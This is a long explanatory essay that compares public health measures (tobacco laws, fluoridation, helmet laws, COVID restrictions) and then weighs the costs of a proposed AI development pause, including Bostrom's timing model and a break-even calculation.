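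Such a campaign is hard to answer, because there is always more to find out. In 1959, a group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians tried, saying that they would welcome more studies but that a doctrine of never judging the evidence until all of it was in would be "a novel one for science." The public was less sure, and in 1958 only 44% of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. By 1968, after the committee's report and the first labels, 78% did.

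The 1965 law that required the label also gave the companies something they wanted, by stopping anyone from requiring another health statement on the packet. Several states and the Federal Trade Commission had been considering their own warnings, and the companies said they couldn't do business nationally under so many different rules. When a federal law displaces state rules, it is called preemption. A lawyer arguing years later that smokers could still sue the companies told the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had given the industry "the preemption it asked for". The law's statement of purpose, as printed by GPO (2008), the government's publishing office, lists protecting commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules alongside informing the public.

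Congress strengthened the warning in a 1969 act that also banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The act, quoted in the court ruling published by FindLaw, also barred states from regulating other cigarette advertising on health grounds. Researchers therefore had little chance to compare states' rules on labels and advertisements the way they later compared seat belt laws. States could still raise taxes and restrict where people smoked.

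Some of the later restrictions came through the courts. In the late 1990s most American states settled lawsuits against the biggest companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to make large yearly payments, stop aiming their marketing at young people and close the research body that had grown out of the 1950s campaign. State attorneys general negotiated these terms, so no legislature had to vote for the restrictions. The companies raised their prices to cover the payments, so smokers provided much of the money.

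### From informing smokers to protecting other people

A warning label is barely paternalistic, because it makes the company say something it would rather not but leaves smokers free to ignore it. Even Mill thought sellers should label poisons.

Minimum ages for buying cigarettes are paternalistic, but they protect children, so few people object. The argument from addiction also applies to adults. The Surgeon General's 1964 committee called smoking "an habituation rather than an addiction", but later reports called nicotine addictive. If many smokers start as teenagers and can't easily stop, their smoking at 40 isn't fully voluntary, and even a soft paternalist can support some interference. This argument is a better reason to pay for treatment than to impose a high tax, which also punishes people who try to quit and fail. It doesn't apply to every smoker, since many have quit and some say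 they don't want to quit.

Indoor smoking bans are meant to protect other people, especially staff who breathe the smoke all day, so their justification isn't paternalistic. The extra risk to bystanders is far smaller than the risk to smokers, and for lung cancer the increase is well under 100%. A committee as strict as the one in 1964 might not have called it proven. Yet smoke-free laws restrict smokers more than any label does, and governments could defend them more easily because bystanders hadn't chosen the risk. Libertarians reply that adults choose which bars to drink and work in, which is reasonable for customers but less so for a bar worker with few other job options.

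In the early 2000s Ireland became the first country to ban smoking nationwide in bars and other enclosed workplaces. Researchers from the International Tobacco Control survey questioned the same Irish smokers before and after the ban, along with smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet. Few of the Irish smokers wanted bars to be completely smoke-free before the ban. Several times as many did afterwards, though still slightly less than half. Support rose much less in the United Kingdom. This is better evidence than the seat belt surveys offer, because the researchers went back to the same people and had a comparison group. It suggests that living under a restriction can make the people it restricts like it more, even when many of them never come to support it.

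Smoking declined slowly, and no single measure changed it as abruptly as Britain's seat belt law changed belt use. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950, and fewer than 30% did by 2005 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). In 2025, 9.8% of all British adults smoked, according to official estimates reported in Clearing the Air's *UK smoking falls below one in 10*. Taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free laws, warnings and, more recently, vaping overlapped so much that nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

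### Banning sales by date of birth

With so few smokers left, some governments are trying to end smoking altogether. The usual method is a generational ban, which forbids shops to sell tobacco to anyone born after a set date, however old they become. New Zealand was the first country to pass one, but a new coalition government repealed it before it took effect. Ministers warned of a black market and wanted the tobacco revenue to help pay for tax cuts. The Maldives then became the first country to enforce a generational ban nationally. Its law forbids the people it covers from buying or using tobacco.

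Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026), from 1 January 2027 shops will commit an offence if they sell any of these products to someone born on or after 1 January 2009, as will adults who buy them for such a person. The Act doesn't make smoking an offence, and people born before 2009 can keep buying cigarettes for life. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the oldest people covered by the ban will become the first British adults who can never legally buy cigarettes.

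Selling cigarettes to under-18s was already illegal, so the Act's main addition is to stop sales to adults born after 2008. Its supporters mostly talk about children. *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (Partridge, 2026), published by the association that represents Britain's local directors of public health, quotes a promise to protect young people "from ever becoming addicted". For a well-informed 40-year-old who wants a cigar in 2049, the law is the cigarette ban that Dworkin called paternalistic. It is on the top rung of the intervention ladder for people born after 2008, and much lower for everyone else.

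The best reply is that most of the people covered have never smoked, so they lose less than a current smoker would, and addiction makes a first cigarette unlike most other choices. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up, but the comparison with smoking is strained because smokers can quit and many have. A more modest defence is that few people who haven't smoked by 25 ever start, so a law that mainly protects teenagers would frustrate only a few adults. This defence accepts restricting a well-informed 40-year-old to protect teenagers, much as a seat belt law restricts a driver who knows the odds, but a 40-year-old who wants to smoke cigars gives up something enjoyable.

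The Act is also unusual because nobody it covers was old enough to vote in the election that chose the Parliament that passed it, while smokers who could vote can still buy cigarettes. That made the law easier to pass, but it weakens the claim that the people affected agreed to it. Those people will be able to vote for its repeal as adults, and New Zealand has already repealed a similar law.

The 75 years of evidence that cigarettes kill can't show whether banning their sale to everyone born on or after a set date will work. New Zealand's law never took effect, and the Maldives' is too recent to have shown much. Researchers in Britain will be able to compare smoking among people born just before and just after the cut-off, but many of those people will have been at school together, and some of the older ones will share cigarettes with the younger ones, which will make the law's effect harder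 to measure.

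## Why are fluoridation and some other health measures still contested?

A health measure does not always win people over, even when the evidence for it is good. Seat belt laws have lasted, and most tobacco restrictions have tightened over time. But fluoridation, which takes no effort from the people it protects and has reached most Americans for decades, was banned in Utah and Florida in 2025. Many states also repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, even though helmets clearly save lives, and the COVID-19 pandemic ended with many American health officials holding less power than before.

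### From a trial in Michigan to the ballot box

Fluoride occurs naturally in water, in amounts that vary from place to place. By the early 1940s H. Trendley Dean, a dentist at the US Public Health Service, had shown that children had less tooth decay where the water contained more fluoride. Too much fluoride stained their teeth, but at about one milligram per litre there was little staining and still much less decay.

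Nobody knew whether adding fluoride would work as well. In January 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add it to its water, while nearby Muskegon added none so that dentists could compare the two cities' children. After 11 years, tooth decay among Grand Rapids children born since the trial began had fallen by more than 60%.

By then the trial had lost its control city. The Public Health Service had endorsed fluoridation in 1950, five years into the trial, and Muskegon began adding fluoride to its own water in 1951. The dentists also knew which city each child came from, which could have influenced what they recorded. But trials in other cities gave similar results, and a 60% drop is a lot to attribute to examiners' expectations. Fluoride toothpaste was not yet in wide use, so it can't explain the change either.

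Many American cities put fluoridation to a vote in the 1950s and 1960s, and voters rejected it more often than they accepted it. Political scientists found that a city was more likely to fluoridate if its mayor or council decided without a referendum. Some opponents feared poisoning, a few suspected a communist plot, and others objected to compulsory medicine. A voter who heard experts promise fewer cavities and neighbours warn of hidden dangers could easily decide that voting no was safer.

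Some communities still vote on fluoridation. Portland, Oregon, rejected it in 2013, as it had several times before. In 2016 voters in seven Maine towns voted 66% to 34% to end it, according to an opponents' newsletter that Food Consumer republished as *Election Day Fluoridation Results, New Interviews, & November's Teleconference* (2016), and their water district shut off the equipment the next day. Even so, more than 200 million Americans, almost two-thirds of the population, receive fluoridated water, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Utah bans fluoride in public drinking water; 1st state to do so*.

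### What does it mean to opt out?

Opting out of a health measure can mean having a legal right to refuse it or a practical way to avoid it. Drivers usually have no legal right to go without a seat belt, but they can leave it unfastened and risk a fine. No law makes anyone drink fluoridated water, but avoiding it means buying bottled water or a suitable filter. Ordinary carbon jug filters remove little fluoride, and the systems that remove most of it cost considerably more. Restaurants and schools also cook with tap water. A poor family that objects to fluoride therefore has the same legal right to avoid it as a rich one but less practical freedom to do so.

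When Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed his state's ban on fluoridation, he objected that people on public water supplies "don't have a choice," as Dillinger reports in *Florida becomes second state in US to ban fluoride*. He did not object to people using fluoride on their own teeth. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, compared fluoridation to being medicated by the government.

Water companies also add chlorine without asking each customer. Florida's law distinguishes chlorine from fluoride by allowing only additives that address drinking water standards, contaminants or water quality. The difference is real, because chlorine makes the water safe to drink while fluoride is meant to improve the drinker's teeth. But that doesn't make improving teeth an illegitimate purpose, especially as some towns' water has always naturally contained as much fluoride as fluoridated water does.

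DeSantis's point about toothpaste is stronger. If fluoridation ends, adults who want fluoride can still buy it cheaply in any supermarket, whereas avoiding fluoridated water is expensive. But a six-year-old whose parents don't bother with brushing can't make that choice. Fluoridation is easiest to defend as protection for such children, to whom Mill's principle never applied. Their parents may still object that the decision was theirs to make.

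A local referendum on fluoridation lets a town refuse it but doesn't let individuals opt out. Residents who lose the vote must live with the result, whether they supported fluoridation or opposed it.

### How much decay does it still prevent?

Dentists' organisations usually quote a figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. ADA News' *Florida second state to ban community water fluoridation* gives it as a 25% reduction in tooth decay. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, was more cautious in its October 2024 review. In studies done since 1975, when fluoride toothpaste had become common, starting fluoridation reduced the number of decayed, missing or filled baby teeth by about 0.24 per child on average and raised the share of children with no decay by about four percentage points. Cochrane's 2015 review,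 based mostly on older studies, had put the reduction at 1.8 baby teeth per child.

Even the small modern figure is uncertain. It came from only two studies of about 2,900 children, and plausible values ranged from half a tooth saved to no benefit. The reviewers also found too little evidence to tell whether fluoridation narrows the gap between rich and poor children, which weakens the argument about children who don't brush.

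The two estimates are closer than they look. Where children have one decayed tooth on average, preventing 0.25 decayed teeth per child is a 25% reduction. The percentage has stayed fairly high partly because there is now less decay to prevent. A city council deciding whether to keep fluoridation should care more about the number of teeth saved, which has almost certainly fallen since 1945. A measure can be well justified when a government adopts it and less so decades later, because people have found another way to get most of the benefit.

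### The dispute over IQ

In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal body that assesses whether chemicals are harmful, concluded with "moderate confidence" that higher fluoride exposure is associated with lower IQ in children. Higher exposure meant, for example, drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, which fewer than 1% of Americans do. American cities that fluoridate aim for 0.7 milligrams, and the NTP found too little evidence to say whether that level affects IQ. The studies came from other countries, including China, India and Mexico, and many involved naturally high fluoride.

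A January 2025 meta-analysis by some of the same scientists found that children's IQ was about 1.6 points lower for each extra milligram of fluoride per litre of urine, which reflects intake from all sources. When the scientists looked only at places with less than 1.5 milligrams per litre of drinking water, they no longer found that IQ fell as fluoride rose. *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter*, from the pro-fluoridation campaign site I Like My Teeth, cites newer American studies from November 2025 and April 2026 that found no harm to cognition.

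Geoffrey Rose's point that small individual effects add up across a population applies to harms as well as benefits. No parent could notice the loss of one IQ point, but across millions of children it would be a serious harm, probably more serious than decay in a quarter of a baby tooth per child. Nobody was measuring children's IQ in Grand Rapids when fluoridation began there in 1945, so the evidence of safety that Rose wanted beforehand has had to come decades later, from places where fluoride exposure was different.

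People can accept everything in the NTP's review and still disagree about fluoridation because they want different safety margins. Regulators often want exposure to be ten times lower than the level at which harm appears, to allow for sensitive people and gaps in the research. The gap between 1.5 and 0.7 is only about a factor of two. But a tenfold margin would put the limit at 0.15, below what many natural water supplies contain, and would give up the benefit to teeth.

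In 2016, Food & Water Watch and other campaigners asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water. The agency refused, and they sued. On 24 September 2024, federal judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an unreasonable risk to children's IQ. His ruling relied on a tenfold safety margin. Even if harm began only at 4 milligrams per litre, that margin would make 0.4 the highest safe level. Chen said expressly that he was not finding with certainty that fluoridated water was harmful. The Act also requires courts to ignore costs and other "nonrisk factors", so he could not consider the benefit to teeth.

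Chen ordered the EPA to respond with some kind of regulation but let the agency choose which. The American Dental Association (ADA) and 12 other groups urged the EPA to appeal and, in a letter, called the ruling a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the science (ADA, 2025).

In May 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges set the ruling aside because of how Chen had run the case (*Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). After a first trial, Chen had paused the case for a year and a half to wait for the NTP's review, which both sides had agreed not to use, and had then held a second trial. The judges said a court must decide on the evidence the parties present. They sent the case back for a decision based only on the first trial.

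So Chen must now decide whether fluoridation is safe while ignoring the most thorough official review of the question. That may be the right rule for courts, but it makes a lawsuit a poor way to settle a scientific dispute. The appeal judges never decided whether 0.7 milligrams per litre is too much, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

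### Bans in Utah and Florida, and a return in Calgary

Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025 without waiting for the courts. Governor Cox signed Utah's ban on 27 March, and it took effect on 7 May. Lawmakers who backed the ban argued that fluoridation cost too much. Most Utah water systems had never added fluoride, but WUSF (2025) reports that about 1.6 million people were losing fluoridated water. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, Utah's act also lets pharmacists prescribe fluoride, so residents who want it can still get it individually. Governor DeSantis signed Florida's ban in May, as part of a farm bill.

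Both governors defended their bans as a matter of personal choice, but the bans also stopped communities from choosing fluoridation. Bloomberg Law's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Community Water Fluoridation* (2025) explains that Utah communities could previously start or stop fluoridation only by majority vote. Connecticut went the other way the same summer, with a law that requires water systems to keep fluoride at existing levels, whatever the federal government later recommends, according to the Connecticut Department of Public Health's *Gov. Lamont signs legislation requiring CT to preserve existing water fluoridation standards* (2025). In all three states, people who disagree with their legislature can no longer persuade their town to do something different.

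Few Americans want either kind of compulsion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans split on fluoridation* reports a national survey of 1,639 adults in April 2026, in which 43% favored fluoridation and 26% opposed it. Respondents were also asked which policy came closest to their view, and answered as follows.

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Every community should have to fluoridate | 20% |
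| Support it, but each community should decide | 23% |
| Oppose it, but each community should decide | 11% |
| No community should be allowed to fluoridate | 11% |
| No opinion | 34% |

Another survey, CareQuest Institute's *Public Opinion on Water Fluoridation*, found that only 6% of respondents supported bans. National figures can't show what people in Utah or Florida thought, but they suggest that a ban can pass without wide public support. Nearly half of the Annenberg survey's respondents said they weren't familiar with fluoridation, and 41% didn't know whether their water had added fluoride. Legislators take little risk when they vote to end something many voters have never noticed.

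Calgary shows what can happen when people do notice. The Canadian city's voters rejected fluoridation several times before approving it in 1989, and its council ended it in 2011, partly to save money. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found decay in the baby teeth of about 65% of Calgary's seven-year-olds, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had kept fluoridation. After considering other differences between the cities, they concluded that ending fluoridation was probably responsible. In 2021, 62% of Calgary voters chose to bring fluoridation back, and the city resumed it in June 2025.

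CareQuest suggests telling people that cavity rates "spiked" in Calgary. This makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because the study compared two cities without random assignment. The gap was still big enough to matter to parents. Ten years passed before the vote to reverse the decision, and the city then needed almost four more to fund and install new equipment.

By late 2026 neither side had won in the United States. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in April 2025 that he would tell the CDC to stop recommending fluoridation, but he has no power to order communities to stop fluoridating their water. The EPA began its own review at about the same time, and Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* describes the agency's plan for assessing the health risks. In August 2026 a Supreme Court justice gave the campaigners until 18 October to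 appeal, according to the court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

Communities continued to decide both for and against fluoridation. The Fluoride Action Network, which campaigns against fluoridation, counted 62 communities that "ended, suspended, or prevented" it between September 2024 and April 2025, though some of those had only declined to start. *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems* (Blythe, 2026) reports that the North Carolina county stopped after conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies, and that county officials also argued for individual choice. But state bans did not spread as opponents had hoped. In *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, a December article in a magazine hostile to fluoridation, Terrell (2026) complained that well-organised dental and public health groups had weakened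 or defeated the bills.

### Why helmet laws fell when seat belt laws survived

Fluoridation's benefit has shrunk and its safety is in dispute, but health measures without these problems are contested too, such as motorcycle helmet laws. According to the federal road safety agency, a helmet cuts a rider's risk of dying in a crash by about 37%. From 1966 the federal government could withhold highway money from states that didn't require helmets, and by 1975 all but three states required them. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and within about four years roughly half the states had repealed or weakened their laws. Most states still don't require every rider to wear a helmet.

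States had passed motorcycle helmet laws to keep their highway money, and many had never been convinced of the case for them. This can only partly explain the repeals, because federal pressure on car makers also produced the seat belt laws, and states that repealed those, such as Massachusetts, later restored them. Almost every adult rides in a car, and most find a belt a slight nuisance at worst, while motorcyclists are a small group, and many ride for pleasure and feel that a helmet spoils it. They formed clubs to fight the helmet laws and went to state capitols in large numbers.

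Most Americans have told pollsters that they favor helmet laws, but few of them would change their vote over the issue, while some riders would. The burden of wearing a helmet looks small when averaged over the whole population, even though it feels heavy to the riders who bear it.

### The heavy burden of COVID-19 restrictions

In 2020 governments closed schools and businesses, banned gatherings and told people to stay at home. They said the restrictions were mainly to protect others from infection, which made them less paternalistic than a helmet law. Early public support was high in many countries. But the restrictions were far more burdensome than any other measure discussed here, and the burden fell unequally. Office workers could often work from home, while waiters and shop assistants lost their jobs or risked infection at work. Young people missed months of school and time with friends,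 though Covid-19 was much more dangerous to the old. Children from poor families fell furthest behind at school.

The evidence was also limited and kept changing. Governments imposed many restrictions at once, and frightened people stayed at home without being told to, so researchers still disagree about how many lives each restriction saved.

In the United States, governors and health officials issued most Covid-19 orders under emergency powers that legislatures had granted years earlier, with shorter crises in mind. In May 2020 Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, largely because the official who issued it had not followed the procedure for making rules. By the end of 2021 about half the states had passed laws limiting what governors or health officials could do in a future emergency. Some of those limits will also apply if a more dangerous disease appears.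 A measure that loses public consent can make later measures harder to pass, even better justified ones.

### What makes people support a health measure?

Researchers have studied public attitudes across hundreds of policies, mostly on smoking, alcohol and diet. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. In 99 of the 105 studies that measured outright support, most people favored at least some form of intervention, so the public does not oppose government action in general.

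People preferred less intrusive measures, which are often the least effective. In one poll, 82% supported labels on alcoholic drinks, which had not been shown to reduce drinking, but only 45% supported a minimum price, which had been shown to reduce it. People were also more willing to restrict others than themselves. Non-smokers backed tobacco controls more than smokers did, measures to protect children were popular, and people accepted intrusive rules for businesses more readily than for individuals. The greater acceptance of rules for businesses should encourage supporters of an AI pause, which would restrict companies directly.

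Support for a measure usually grew after it took effect, especially for smoking bans, and it grew more among smokers than nonsmokers. Diepeveen and colleagues suggest that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they already do, or prefer whatever is normal. But three studies found that support for strict alcohol controls declined over the years.

This may help explain why fluoridation is still contested after eighty years. People who have to buckle up or smoke outdoors find out how little the rule bothers them. Fluoridation gives them nothing to get used to, and a child without cavities can't know whether fluoride was the reason. A measure that people barely notice is easy to introduce, but it may also win few defenders. This explanation is a guess, because the review didn't cover fluoridation.

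If people oppose a measure because they doubt it works, evidence that it works should reduce their opposition. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 randomised experiments in which some people received evidence about a policy and others did not.

| What people were told | Number of results | Participants | Standardised effect | Equivalent change in support |
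|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy works | 35 | 30,858 | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) | From 50% to 54% |
| The policy fails or does harm | 10 | 5,078 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | From 50% to 44% |

The standardised effect of 0.11 means that average support rose by about a ninth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary. That is small, though four points could decide a close referendum. Bad news seems to have had slightly more effect than good news, but the ranges for the size of the two effects overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as weak for 26 of the 35 results on effectiveness and strong for none. Most of the experiments also gave people a single message with no opposing argument, unlike a real campaign.

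Evidence that a health policy works affects public support less than other features of the policy do. *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption* (Reynolds, Archer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 7,058 people in England, in which the kind of policy and the behavior it targeted affected acceptability more than evidence of effectiveness did. In a later experiment with about 5,200 people, reported in *Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health*, the behavior targeted explained about three times as much of the variation in support as the evidence did. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to win the argument with a good study alone.

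### Comparing the measures

The table compares these cases with seat belts and smoking bans. Its entries are quite simplified, and people who opposed a measure would describe some of the burdens differently.

| Measure | Burden | Evidence at the time | Who enacted it | Opting out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt laws | A few seconds a trip | Strong | Legislatures, often after industry lobbying | Illegal but easy | Lasted, and nearly everyone complies |
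| Indoor smoking bans | Smokers must go outside | Strong for smokers, weaker for bystanders | Mostly legislatures | Smoke elsewhere | Lasted, and support grew |
| Fluoridation | No effort, but a disputed risk | Promising in 1945, strong by the mid-1950s, weaker now | Councils, voters and states | Legal but costly | Widespread, but two states ban it |
| Motorcycle helmet laws | Slight for most people, real for some riders | Strong | States under federal pressure | Illegal and easy to spot | About half the states repealed or weakened them |
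| COVID-19 restrictions | Heavy and unequal | Thin and changing | Mostly officials with emergency powers | Very hard | Ended, and many states cut officials' powers |

Helmet laws show that strong evidence doesn't guarantee that a health measure will last, and fluoridation shows that a low burden doesn't either. In Calgary, people kept arguing over fluoridation even though the city could test the measure and undo it. Legislatures can also repeal a restriction before it takes effect, as New Zealand did with its generational tobacco ban.

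Five cases can't show how much each feature matters, because the features tend to occur together. COVID-19 restrictions imposed a heavy burden, rested on thin evidence and were enacted in an emergency, so nobody can tell from them which feature did most to turn people against the rules. The five cases are also famous, unlike most health rules. Few people could name a campaign against adding iodine to salt or vitamins to flour. Researchers could learn more than this table can show by comparing the hundreds of city votes on fluoridation, or the decisions every American state has made about helmets.

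The table is least informative about heavy restrictions. Only one of the five measures required most people to give up a great deal, and governments imposed it during an emergency that everyone could see.

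## What would an AI pause cost, and who would pay?

A seat belt doesn't make a car less useful. A pause might likewise leave today's AI as useful as it is now, but it would delay whatever better systems could do. That burden would be slight if those systems would only have written better advertisements, but if they would have cured cancer, some people would die because of the delay. The burden would also fall unevenly, since developers and investors would lose money immediately while most people who already use AI would notice little.

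### Developers, investors and present users

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that the long pause they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forgo useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence could well cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Some models available in 2025 had already passed the treaty's limit, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty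 would also ban some research on training methods, and it might last for decades.

Developers' losses are the easiest part of a pause's burden to justify, because a company has no strong claim to profits from a product that endangers other people. But pension savers also own shares in these companies, and some of the systems a pause would prevent might be safe.

The draft treaty would let people keep using the AI they have now. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is less clear. The summary by Sanders and Casar lists no exemption for products already on sale, and it would have a federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Few users would miss those capabilities. They would mainly lose future improvements,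 which makes their burden small and easy to overlook.

### Patients waiting for better medicine

Opponents of a ban usually point to the people who would gain from later systems. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the Act, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He said these benefits "are already tangible", while the dire risks mostly "remain speculative".

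Comparing tangible benefits with predicted disasters is uneven, because the tangible benefits come from systems that already exist, and many of those could stay in use under a ban. The medicines a ban would delay are also predictions. ITIF also expects China to keep developing AI whatever the United States does. If so, some of the cures would arrive anyway, perhaps later or at a higher price for Americans.

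Opponents of the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made a similar case. R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*, by three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission, cited testimony from Cleveland Clinic researchers who described using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and to find treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The three also hoped for cheaper energy from better nuclear reactors, but acknowledged that many of these advances would take years to develop and adopt even without a pause. If clinical trials are the slowest step, a year's pause in AI might delay a treatment by less than a year.

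The patients who would die during a pause are statistical lives, as are the victims of a possible AI disaster. If a government counts the disaster's victims when it argues for a pause, it also has to count these patients.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to worry about extinction from AI, compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). He thinks this comparison is better than the common one to Russian roulette. Without the operation, a small daily risk of death adds up until the patient dies, probably within months. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it brings many more years of better health.

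Everyone now alive will die of something, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure all diseases and reverse aging. Refusing to build it would therefore not be safe for people alive today.

This argument takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. The surgery analogy depends on this stance because it compares each person, who is dying, to a heart patient. Humanity as a whole isn't dying, since people keep having children, so the analogy doesn't apply to someone who cares whether there are any people in 200 years.

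Bostrom begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

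(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 that people already had, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The first two rows of the table are Bostrom's, and the others apply the same formula to smaller gains.

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy | The same, counting life after the launch as twice as good |
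|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 45 | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| 42 | 4.8% | 52.4% |

A small chance of an enormous gain also has a large effect on the average. Suppose a superintelligence that did no harm had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and a 90% chance of adding nothing. The average would still be 176 years, and launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 77%. Supporters of a pause also multiply a huge stake by an uncertain probability, so neither side can easily dismiss the other's method.

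### How long would it be worth waiting?

A government could also delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year, and people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. It is worth waiting as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

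where p is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, derived from the same formula, gives the risk at which waiting any longer stops being worthwhile.

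| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk low enough to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

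Delaying for a few years can be right even for someone who cares only about people alive today. If the risk is 50% and halves every year, waiting the first year removes 25 percentage points of risk, while each person has only about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. After about four years, too little risk remains to justify waiting longer. If progress on safety is slow, waiting is less attractive because people die during the delay for little gain in safety. Under the model, launching at a 50% risk can then be the better choice, because very long lives are given so much weight.

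The results depend more on the other assumptions when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good as well, launching immediately is best again. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the same changes only move the best delay between about seven and eleven years.

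In a further version, Bostrom separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, from the period between its creation and its wide release. He expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause begins when AGI arrives and lasts about nine months. If governments could also speed up development, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

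The paper supports a short, late pause, whereas the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start as soon as the bill became law. Bostrom's timing assumes that developers can study a finished AGI without losing control of it, and that they would then hold it back.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1 in 40 would kill over 200 million people in the first year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 0.75% of the population. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people are unlikely to die soon. With the actual rate in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because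 people now alive will die at higher rates as they age.

Bostrom also sets aside future generations, and he warns that a real pause could go wrong in ways his model leaves out, such as by causing a recession or becoming permanent. He concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation compares the lives a pause might save with the lives that might be lost to the delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. If advanced AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived, a one-year pause would result in 62 million more deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 83 million lives in expectation. For the lives saved to equal the lives lost, the pause must cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points (62/83).

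| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year pause | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.075 points |
| A hundredth | 620,000 | 0.0075 points |

Ending all deaths at once is an extreme assumption, since even a perfect drug takes time to manufacture and distribute. Preventing a tenth of deaths would still be an extraordinary achievement for medicine. If AI made that possible, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in shared risk from the earlier example would be just enough to justify a year's pause.

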